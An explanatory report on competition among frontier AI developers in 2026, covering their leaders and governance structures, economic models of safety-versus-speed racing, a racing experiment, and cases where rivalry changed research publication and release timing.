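# Competition between frontier AI developers and the influence of their leaders

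## Who are the frontier developers and who leads them?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. At the end of 2026, five Western organisations fit that description: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which makes Grok. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are some months behind with "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run.

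The public knows these companies largely through a few people: Sam Altman at OpenAI, Dario Amodei at Anthropic, Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind, Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceXAI. Altman and Musk co-founded OpenAI, and both Anthropic and xAI grew out of later breaks with it. Journalists often explain the industry by its leaders' temperaments. In early 2026, Axios' *AI infighting hits a boiling point* sorted AI chief executives into researchers, who favour caution and collaboration, and entrepreneurs, who want to move fast. It ended by suggesting that the outcome of the race might depend less on the chief executive than on the AI itself. Judging between these two views requires knowing what each leader is entitled to decide.

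### Legal forms and formal authority

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market flotation, the directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a named purpose: the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Because these have no fixed weights, the duty gives directors more room to spend money on safety but does not set an amount. OpenAI's operating company also became a public benefit corporation in its October 2025 restructuring, with a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, above it.

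Dual-class shares give some holders, often founders, more votes per share than others. A founder who owns 15 of every 100 shares, each carrying ten votes, casts 150 votes against 85 from everyone else. A founder can therefore sell most of the company and still control it. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, both have dual-class shares.

The position in December 2026 was as follows.

| Developer | Leader | Founding date | Legal form | Final formal authority |
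|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive | 2015 | Privately held public benefit corporation | The board, whose members the OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive | 2021 | Public benefit corporation, on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 | The board; a trust generally elects most directors, and the founders hold 50.1% of votes on general matters |
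| Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu, senior vice president (Demis Hassabis is chair) | 2010; part of Google since 2014 | Unit of Alphabet, a listed company with dual-class shares | Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its board; Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold high-vote shares |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive; Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer | 2004; its Superintelligence Labs, 2025 | Listed company with dual-class shares | Zuckerberg, through his high-vote shares |
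| SpaceXAI | Elon Musk, chief executive of SpaceX | 2023, as xAI | Part of SpaceX, a listed Texas corporation | Musk, with more than 82% of votes at the June 2026 listing |

Hassabis no longer runs Google DeepMind from day to day. He and Pichai announced the change on 5 August 2026 in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. The announcement followed model delays and a string of prominent departures, according to Nolan (2026) in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Hassabis became the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Gizmodo reported that he would continue to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Kavukcuoglu, previously the laboratory's chief technology officer, now oversees the development of Gemini, frontier research, and the teams for the Gemini app and for outside developers, according to a description by Pichai quoted in 9to5Google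 (2026). Kavukcuoglu does not have the title of chief executive and reports to Pichai, who does.

Anthropic's arrangement is the most complicated. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds a special class of shares that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds another special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither holding includes a right to profits. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, because together with the employees they can overrule the trust. On this reading, the trust would take charge only once enough founders had left.

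SpaceX is much simpler. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists it as a Texas corporation with Musk as chief executive. Digital Journal's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026), the source of the 82% figure, adds that he is also chief technology officer and board chairman. SpaceXAI has no separate shareholders who could object to what Musk does with it. At Meta, Zuckerberg has delegated the AI work to Wang, who still held the post in late November, when The New Indian Express published *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026).

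### Where the companies stand

The lead in models rarely lasts. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, from spring 2026, described it passing from OpenAI in the autumn of 2025 to Google and then to Anthropic, whose coding tool had spread rapidly, with OpenAI already catching up again. In late October, Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had struggled with practical model quality during the third quarter, while OpenAI's Astra model had impressed people. At the end of the year, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Meta and SpaceXAI behind them.

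Revenue is harder to compare. Anthropic had to disclose its finances for its IPO, and Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. Mowshowitz put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, about half of the nine-month total, but considered it a poor quarter because quarterly growth had slowed to 45% and the company had struggled relative to OpenAI. Anthropic also posted a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months. Most of this is an accounting effect. Investors held notes convertible into shares, which rose in value with the company, and the accounts treat that rise as a cost. According to Mowshowitz, the business took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year.

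There is no equally good figure for the others. OpenAI postponed its own stock market listing and, as a private company, does not have to publish quarterly accounts. Google, Meta and SpaceX do publish them, but so much of their revenue comes from search, social media and rockets that the totals are a poor measure of their AI sales.

Anthropic ended the autumn ahead of OpenAI in funding. Its IPO price of $83 a share was above the expected range of $70 to $78 and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, put the sum raised at $81 billion. Oreskovic put it at $79.4 billion, still more than SpaceX raised at its June listing. Seven business partners agreed to buy another $26 billion of non-voting stock.

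OpenAI had a harder time raising money. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reported a first instalment of $11 billion in early November. *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) cites CNBC as putting the total at $15 billion by 12 November. According to a Bloomberg story carried by the Chinese finance site 金融界 in *消息称OpenAI完成110亿美元首期新融资 估值1.25万亿美元* (2026), OpenAI first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but cut the plan back when investors sold AI stocks heavily. Anthropic went to market less than two weeks after OpenAI's first instalment, while investors were still nervous, and increased its offer from 825 million shares to 980 million.

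In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might mark the shares down because Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, must balance profit against a public purpose. If any did, the discount was too small to keep the price within its expected range.

### What they compete for

Customers can easily switch developers. Several corporate technology managers told Axios in the spring that they avoid long commitments to any one model so they can switch as the ranking changes, and executives at Wall Street banks said they wanted to offer their staff several models at once. A developer that falls behind for a quarter may therefore lose business within that quarter, though the loss is less serious because those customers can easily return.

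Frontier developers need so much capital because computing power is expensive. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about 24 times its revenue for the first nine months of 2026, and expected it to need more. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the flotation. The commitments stretch over years, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but Anthropic can meet its commitments only if revenue keeps growing fast or investors keep providing money. OpenAI is in a similar position. Axios, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had privately questioned whether the company could fund future computing contracts unless revenue grew faster.

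The competitors are also one another's suppliers and shareholders. Google, whose Gemini competes with Claude, and the chipmaker Nvidia are among the partners buying Anthropic's non-voting stock. Amazon invested early in Anthropic and sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service. One investor with stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that a single dominant laboratory would be the bigger concern. Such investors do not push for one company to defeat the others, but they also do little to slow any of them down.

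Researchers are scarcer than money, and they can leave. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reported that Metz moved from OpenAI to Meta's Superintelligence Labs in August 2026. He had returned to OpenAI only earlier that year, after working at Thinking Machines, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. Fried called Metz the latest of several leading researchers to move between multiple rival laboratories.

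Government favour is the hardest of these prizes to measure. *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) reports that when President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence" to replace "artificial intelligence", Musk said within days that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI. He had set no date for the change as of 5 October, according to *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order* (Constantin, 2026). Government disfavour can affect a company much more than a name change does. The US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that warns military buyers and their contractors off a supplier. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled the designation unlawful retaliation, according to the chronology in *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

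### Telling the person from the pressure

This competition matters here because it affects a developer's direction: what it researches, how fast it moves, what it releases under which safeguards, and which public rules it supports. A developer sets out part of its direction in its safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. A framework might commit the company to tighter security and stronger filters once tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Each company writes its own framework and can change it, so a revision may itself be a change of direction.

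Personal influence, institutional structure and competitive pressure could each help explain the direction a developer takes. Personal influence is the difference a particular leader makes compared with a plausible replacement. Institutional structure is the ownership, voting rights, boards, charters, contracts and laws that determine who may decide what. Competitive pressure is what a developer gains by moving ahead of rivals and loses by falling behind, whoever is in charge. If Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus correctly, it contains a clear case of competitive pressure, because the business plan depends on using AI to build better AI and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

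A leader's preferences, competition and shareholder pressure are hard to distinguish as causes of a decision. Suppose a chief executive moves a model's release from March to February by dropping two weeks of testing. The executive may like speed and have thought the tests excessive. A rival may have announced a similar model for mid-February, and customers on short contracts may have been about to leave. Or the main shareholder may have wanted good news before a funding round. Outsiders see the same early release in every case, and asking the executive does not settle the question, because "we had no choice" is a more comfortable answer than "I wanted to". The causes also affect each other, since a leader who enjoys racing will find a rival's announcement more alarming than a cautious leader would.

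A useful test of a leader's personal influence is whether a plausible replacement, under the same owners and rivals, would have chosen differently. If the likely successors would also have released in February, the leader's preference for speed, even if real, did not affect the date. If most of them would have waited for the tests, the decision counts as personal influence, even though a rival's announcement prompted it.

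A plausible replacement must be someone the same board or owner might really have appointed. This makes personal influence hard to show, because boards tend to choose people who share their aims, and a leader who stands out from the general public can still be much like the two or three colleagues next in line. The comparison is harder still for founders with voting control, because a replacement would not ordinarily inherit their votes, such as Musk's 82% at SpaceX. The cleanest approach is to imagine a replacement with the same powers, and to count the powers as institutional structure and how the leader uses them as personal influence.

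Evidence of a leader's influence on a decision is always indirect, because nobody can rerun the decision under someone else. Useful evidence includes whether the plan existed before a rival acted, whether colleagues with the same information argued for something else, and what companies under other leaders did in the same month. Even a change of leader doesn't isolate the leader's influence. Delays and departures led Google DeepMind to change leaders, and they may explain any difference in its conduct since August as much as Kavukcuoglu does.

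Sometimes the test gives different results for different parts of a decision. Zuckerberg and Wang have described how one phone call led to Meta Superintelligence Labs. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) retells their account and puts the resulting bet at more than $100 billion. Another chief executive with Meta's money and rivals would very probably have spent heavily on AI too, but would have been much less likely to build the effort around Wang, then still in his twenties, on the strength of a call and a memo. The size of the bet therefore seems to be mostly due to competitive pressure, and the choice of Wang mostly due to Zuckerberg. However, the story comes from Zuckerberg and Wang themselves, who have the most reason to tell it favorably.

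## Why would competing developers go faster than they would jointly choose?

Most formal models of AI competition leave out leaders. The developers in these models have the same aims and incentives, so if they go faster than they would jointly choose, competition is the only possible cause. The models are therefore a useful baseline for judging leaders' influence. A leader's preference for speed may add little if identical developers with ordinary commercial aims would race anyway, but leaders have more room to make a difference if those developers would race only under some conditions.

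Racing means developing as fast as possible because rivals may otherwise get ahead. Pacing means holding capability growth to a speed that safety work can match. Developers can all prefer pacing and still race. Suppose two developers could each spend six extra months testing a model. If both do, they stay level and both face less danger. If only one does, it loses customers to the other and still faces the danger from the other's model. Each may therefore skip the extra testing, even though both would have signed a binding agreement to do it.

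### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this problem, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

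A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This can happen because a developer can know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e, because the winner's identity matters only if the AI works. With n teams, the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. Teams stop cutting when the gain, ε × s × e/μ, equals the expected loss, ε/n. This gives s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that figure is above 1.

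With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers the chance of disaster to zero for two teams and to 60% for five.

Extra rivals leave each team with less to lose by cutting a corner, because each team is less likely to win and so less likely to be the one whose missing precautions cause the disaster. The gain from cutting the corner stays at ε/μ however many rivals there are. A higher μ discourages cutting corners, because skipping precautions helps less when differences in ability are large.

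Information can also increase the danger. If two teams have full enmity and μ = 2, and neither knows its own or the other's capability, both choose complete safety and there is no risk. If each knows only its own capability, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 33% chance of disaster, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate. If both capabilities are public, the chance is 42%, because the stronger team keeps only as much safety as its lead allows, which is very little when the other team is close behind.

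There are exceptions. Public information can be safer than private information when capability matters little and enmity is low. Adding teams reduces the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that did not need to take risks.

The model's main weakness is that it has only one decision and one permanent winner. Real customers switch between developers from quarter to quarter, so arriving first gives a developer an advantage but not a permanent win.

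### The prize and the shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons for racing. Developers compete for a commercial prize, and part of the danger created by each developer's speed falls on others (the hazard externality).

In the main calculation, three developers each own computing power that doubles every six months. They give 5% of it to safety research and choose how to divide the rest between capability research and customers. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys the business of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps its ordinary business, and one also wins a prize worth three times as much as that business. A developer that finishes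 a year ahead of two rivals that finish together has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three when all three finish together.

Going slower gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to AI that is already dangerous. With Gan's numbers the first effect is larger, so delay reduces the danger. A developer accepts a month of delay only if it reduces the danger by enough. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe. A rate of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12, or about an 11% chance of catastrophe.

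Under a common rule that sets one research share for all three developers, a month of delay costs only the usual discount on later profits, so it is worth accepting if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. A developer choosing alone needs a reduction of about 0.083, which is 33 times as large. A catastrophe would destroy all three businesses, but each developer counts only the loss of its own, which triples the required reduction to 0.0075. Delay also lowers the developer's chance of winning the prize, which adds another 0.075.

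As a result, the three racing developers use 50% of their computing power for capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximises their joint profits, they use 0.06% for research and finish in 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. If the rule can delay them by at most a year, the best option is to finish in 30 months, with a 47% chance.

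The research share has to fall so far because halving it does not double the time. With Gan's values, the arrival date T in months, for a research share of x%, follows from

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

The formula has a square root because quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles the pace of research. For the same reason, computing power that doubles every six months doubles the pace only every twelve, which is why T is divided by 12. Halving research makes x 25. The last bracket is 2.83 − 1 = 1.83, and the square root of 50/25 is 1.41. Their product is 2.59, and adding 1 gives 3.59. Since 3.59 is 2 to the power 1.84, T is 12 × 1.84, or 22.1 months.

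If pace were proportional to research spending, halving that spending would have extended the work to 36 months. Making pace proportional to the square root of spending is alone enough to reduce that to about 25 months. Growing computing power accounts for the rest of the reduction, because the slower developer has more of it when it reaches the later stages.

A developer that slows down moderately on its own therefore loses fairly little. If one of the three halved its research and the others did not react, it would arrive about four months late, and its chance of the prize would fall from 33% to about 27%. The slowdown would also do little for safety, since the others would keep going at full speed.

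These figures describe a scenario, not any real company. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of developers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the growth of computing power and the size of the prize, then chose the strength of the contest so that racing developers would put exactly 50% into research. The calculation therefore shows only how powerful the prize would have to be for profit-seeking developers to race this fast despite a danger this large.

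Even within the scenario, it is hard to say how much of the racing is due to the contest, because the answer depends on which force Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total fall to the level under the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the chance to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total fall. The contest's average share over both orders is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the harm gives every advantage of speed, including better odds of the prize, three times the weight relative to the harm.

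The answer also depends on how dangerous full speed is. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe rather than 75%, the contest's share is 69% if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second. The average is 44%, which makes the hazard externality the larger cause. If the chance is below about 12%, impatience for profits and the externality would push developers past a 50% research share even without a contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, though respondents were not asked to assume full speed. Someone who shares their view could explain racing without the prize.

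### More rivals, and one that holds back

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model how the number of competitors affects the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm in the model divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, AGI arrives sooner, and catastrophe is more likely.

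They also find that achieving AGI has a positive expected value for a firm only when the number of firms is below a critical threshold, yet firms still race above it. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but below the threshold they can also make it safer, because each firm can do more safety work.

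The number of developers also matters a great deal in Gan's scenario. Two racing developers put 11% of their computing power into research and take about 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four or five put in 95% and take less than 15 months, with an 81% chance of catastrophe. This assumes the industry's total danger at a given research share stays the same as developers join. If each newcomer adds danger of its own, developers may do less research, but the total danger still rose in the cases Gan calculated.

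The 95% figure warrants caution because, with the other 5% going to safety, it leaves no computing power for customers. No frontier developer could operate like that for long, since customers' payments help fund the computing power. Gan acknowledges leaving this revenue out of the developers' aims.

According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm that can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down as well. Gan's results are less encouraging. If one of the three developers cuts research to 0.06%, the level set by the common rule, the other two only go from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. With a smaller prize, rivals could speed up in response to a small slowdown. Still, 18 percentage points would be a large effect for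 one company's decision, if its leader could make the decision and keep to it.

A leader who wants restraint therefore has good reason to ask for rules that bind everyone, but so does a leader who cares only about profit. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that common limits relieve firms of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. A chief executive's call for regulation is thus weak evidence of unusual values.

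### When restraint can hold

In Gan's model, developers choose a research share once and keep it. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two firms can see what the other is doing and change speed at any moment. The paper examines whether profit-seeking firms could slow frontier development without government intervention, a question raised by Dario Amodei's proposal for a slowdown that same month.

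A firm's speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety improves at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm's capability is at or below the safety level. Above that level, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits, and the disaster rate can rise as the gap widens. A firm's profit rises by α for each unit of its own capability and falls by a smaller amount, β, for each unit of its rival's.

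The outcome depends on how the hazard compares with two thresholds. Suppose both firms' capabilities are level with safety. If both race, each gains capability faster than under pacing by 1 − g. The rival's advance offsets part of the benefit, so each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is below this threshold, a firm gains by racing even if its rival immediately does the same, so lasting restraint cannot be an equilibrium.

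If the rival will race whatever happens, a firm that slows to the speed of safety gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth, because its restraint no longer holds the rival back. When the hazard is below this second, higher threshold, racing is the best reply to racing. Between the two thresholds, two firms can pace indefinitely if each expects the other to pace, but they will race if each expects the other to race, even though both would prefer to pace. Above the second threshold, pacing can be an equilibrium but racing at all times cannot.

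In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both outcomes are possible. If its rival never slows, a leading firm that slows down until the rival catches up earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, while one that races from the start earns 0.3448. The difference is only about 1.5%, partly because the hazard is close to the upper threshold, but it is enough to keep a purely profit-seeking firm racing.

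Faster safety progress lowers both thresholds. If g rises to 0.9 in the same example, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller hazard is enough to support restraint. Greater patience also favors restraint, because the worst dangers of a race come late. Firms in this model hold back when the danger to their own profits is large and race when it is small, whatever the harm to everyone else. If capability is already far ahead of safety, the leading firm may keep racing even when the hazard is above the second threshold, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much.

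Restraint is harder when firms can hide their capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see a rival's model only when the rival deploys it, after a delay L. A firm that secretly starts racing builds a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. When the hazard is between the two thresholds, pacing may hold if the delay is short but breaks down if it is long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies, so that rivals learn of new capabilities before release.

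Armstrong and colleagues found what looks like the opposite because the teams in their model act only once, so learning that a rival is close can only frighten a team into dropping precautions. A firm that will act again can use the same information to reward restraint and punish a breach. Sharing the research itself would have a stronger effect. In Gan's model, if every developer published its capability findings at once, nobody could get ahead and all would slow to the speed of the common rule. But real developers have much to lose by publishing, and foreign rivals would read the findings too.

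### An experiment with paid participants

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tests whether people behave as these models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online, matched them in pairs and asked each to act for a company in a technological race. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

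In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Two safe players earned 1 unit each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the proportion of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time when the maximum was 60% had a 30% chance of losing everything.

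Under these rules, two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 units each over nine rounds. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 each under the 10% cap, 27 under the 60% cap and 7 under the 90% cap. A pair that could make a binding agreement would therefore have chosen Safe under the two higher caps. From the second round on, participants actually chose Unsafe in 64% of decisions under the 10% cap and about 56% under each of the other two.

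Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected safer choices under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, but found practically no difference. They also expected a participant's general taste for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe choices, but it did not. They added the 10% cap after seeing how people behaved. Unsafe choices were more common under that cap, which is unsurprising because participants earn slightly more there by playing unsafe together than by playing safe together.

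The positive findings come from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns that researchers did not commit to testing beforehand. In the clearest finding, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high when the rival's last move was Unsafe. This estimate comes from the simplest regression that includes the rival's last move. An alternative analysis, which allows some pairs to be more unsafe than others throughout, gives a smaller effect that just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent reaction to rivals may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

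The evidence on falling behind is weaker, although the paper's title relies on it. Being behind predicted unsafe choices when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, but this was significant only when the analysis also included each player's first choice of the game. In the simplest regression, the estimate had, if anything, the opposite sign.

Although the participants played for £2 and AI companies spend billions, the experiment can show that racing does not require an unusual leader. The participants had no shareholders, no ideology about AI and no history with their rivals, yet more than half of their choices were unsafe even when this was bad for the pair. They also saw their rival's move after every round, which favours restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

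The experiment cannot show how strongly companies respond to one another. Every participant had a rival, so there was no group without competition to compare against. The danger fell only on the winner who had taken the risks, so the experiment left out the hazard externality. Participants were anonymous and would probably never meet again, whereas the heads of frontier developers know each other and compete for years. A company's decision to release a model also involves many people, some of whom may object.

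### Where a leader's values could enter

The formal models treat each developer as a single person with fixed aims, so they include no board that could stop a chief executive from racing or dismiss one for slowing down. They leave out reputation, apart from the memory of past moves that supports restraint in Fudenberg and Koh. They also leave out customers who pay for reliability. A bank may pay more for an AI model that makes fewer mistakes, in which case some safety work earns money and speeds up sales. Customer demand gives developers less reason to guard against rare catastrophes, which customers cannot observe in ordinary use.

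The models also give every developer the same values. Each nevertheless contains at least one quantity that a particular leader could change.

| Model | Where values could enter | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | How bad a rival's success seems compared with a disaster | Lower enmity leads to more precautions |
| Gan | How much harm to others the leader counts, and how much winning matters | Delay becomes acceptable for a smaller reduction in danger |
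| Fudenberg and Koh | Patience, and concern for losses outside the firm | Pacing is easier to sustain |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Willingness to make a credible commitment to caution | Rivals slow down too |

Enmity measures how bad a leader considers a rival's success relative to a disaster. A leader who detests a rival but considers a disaster a thousand times worse than that rival's success has very low enmity. A leader who believes that only their own company can be trusted with powerful AI has high enmity, even if they sincerely care about safety. Leaders who worry equally about disaster could therefore choose very different speeds.

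In the experiment, participants who chose Unsafe in the first round, before seeing any of their rival's moves, were somewhat more likely to choose it later. This link weakens once the analysis includes the rival's moves, so a participant's disposition seems to matter less here than what the rival does.

Gan's scenario gives a rough idea of how much leaders' values could reduce the risk. Removing the hazard externality makes each developer count the full danger that its own research adds. A leader who cared about the other companies' losses as much as their own would do nearly the same. With three such leaders still competing for the prize, research falls from 50% to 3.1% and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 33%. One such leader could achieve much less, since even an almost complete halt at one company leaves the chance at 57%. Neither calculation counts harm to the public, which might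 persuade a leader to go slower still.

Leaders' values may also explain some decisions that seem to result from competition. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which applies similar reasoning to the race between the United States and China, cites the closing of safety teams at major AI laboratories as evidence that developers are giving up safety for speed. But leaders who never thought the teams were worth their cost would have closed them even if they had no rivals.

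## What has competition changed in research, releases and safety promises?

A company may hide its research, hurry a release or weaken a safety promise for reasons unrelated to its rivals. Competition is a likely cause when a rival moved first and the company would otherwise have had little reason to change. The best-documented cases concern Google DeepMind's research, OpenAI's releases, and the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic.

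### Research at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind became known for its published research. Its AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go, and AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins from their genetic sequence. In 2017, Google's researchers also described the transformer, the design that ChatGPT and most other chatbots use, in a published paper that rivals could read and build on for free.

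In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had become much more careful about what it published. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists and described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. DeepMind now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper deserved publication, according to the part of the article reproduced in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

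DeepMind's new publishing process made it harder to publish commercially valuable techniques and studies that might expose weaknesses in Google's products. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports DeepMind's reply that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its rules so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field.

The lead in models can change hands within six months, so a technique held back that long may reach rivals only after it has stopped giving an advantage. An embargo also prevents the immediate sharing of findings that, in Gan's model, would slow developers down. When a developer holds back papers on weaknesses in its products, other developers can't use them to look for the same faults in their own models.

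OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the following April Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. The Financial Times linked DeepMind's new commercial role to investors' concern that Google had lost its early lead to OpenAI. One former engineer told Nolan that "anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab", and that they were then suddenly asked to build products for Google. DeepMind has since organised itself more tightly around improving and selling Gemini, and current and former staff linked this change to recent departures.

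Ownership is also part of the explanation. Google had owned DeepMind since 2014 and could direct its work, and a laboratory with no products would have had less to protect. But ownership alone does not explain why the restrictions came years later, when competition gave Google a reason to introduce them.

The reassignment of AlphaFold's authors is weaker evidence. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had moved most of the original paper's authors to other work during the previous year. Some went to projects related to Gemini, but others went to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or drug discovery at Isomorphic Labs. Nolan doesn't say how many went to each. The AlphaFold2 paper was also about five years old by then, and teams often disperse after a project succeeds. DeepMind was still adding expertise in robotics and in machine learning for science, according to Zeki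 Data, which tracks technical staff. It was therefore still pursuing science, although Gemini now had higher priority in staffing.

### Bringing releases forward

The best account of a rival hastening a release concerns ChatGPT. In late 2022 OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Altman immediately told employees to speed up a competing product, according to four people who spoke to Reuters for BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. Reuters suggested that without the rivalry the generative AI boom might not have arrived so quickly.

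The order of events supports this, but two weeks is too short to build a large language model, so OpenAI must already have had the underlying model and probably much of the product. The news about Anthropic seems to have changed the release date, but by how much depends on when OpenAI would otherwise have released ChatGPT, which is unclear from the story. If OpenAI would have released it in January 2023, the rivalry brought the boom forward by a few weeks. If OpenAI had no firm plan for a public chatbot, the effect could have been much larger.

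Altman reacted to a rival again in December 2025, when he declared a "code red" inside OpenAI about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. He postponed other projects, including advertising, so that staff could improve ChatGPT. This change may have delayed some products and sped up others.

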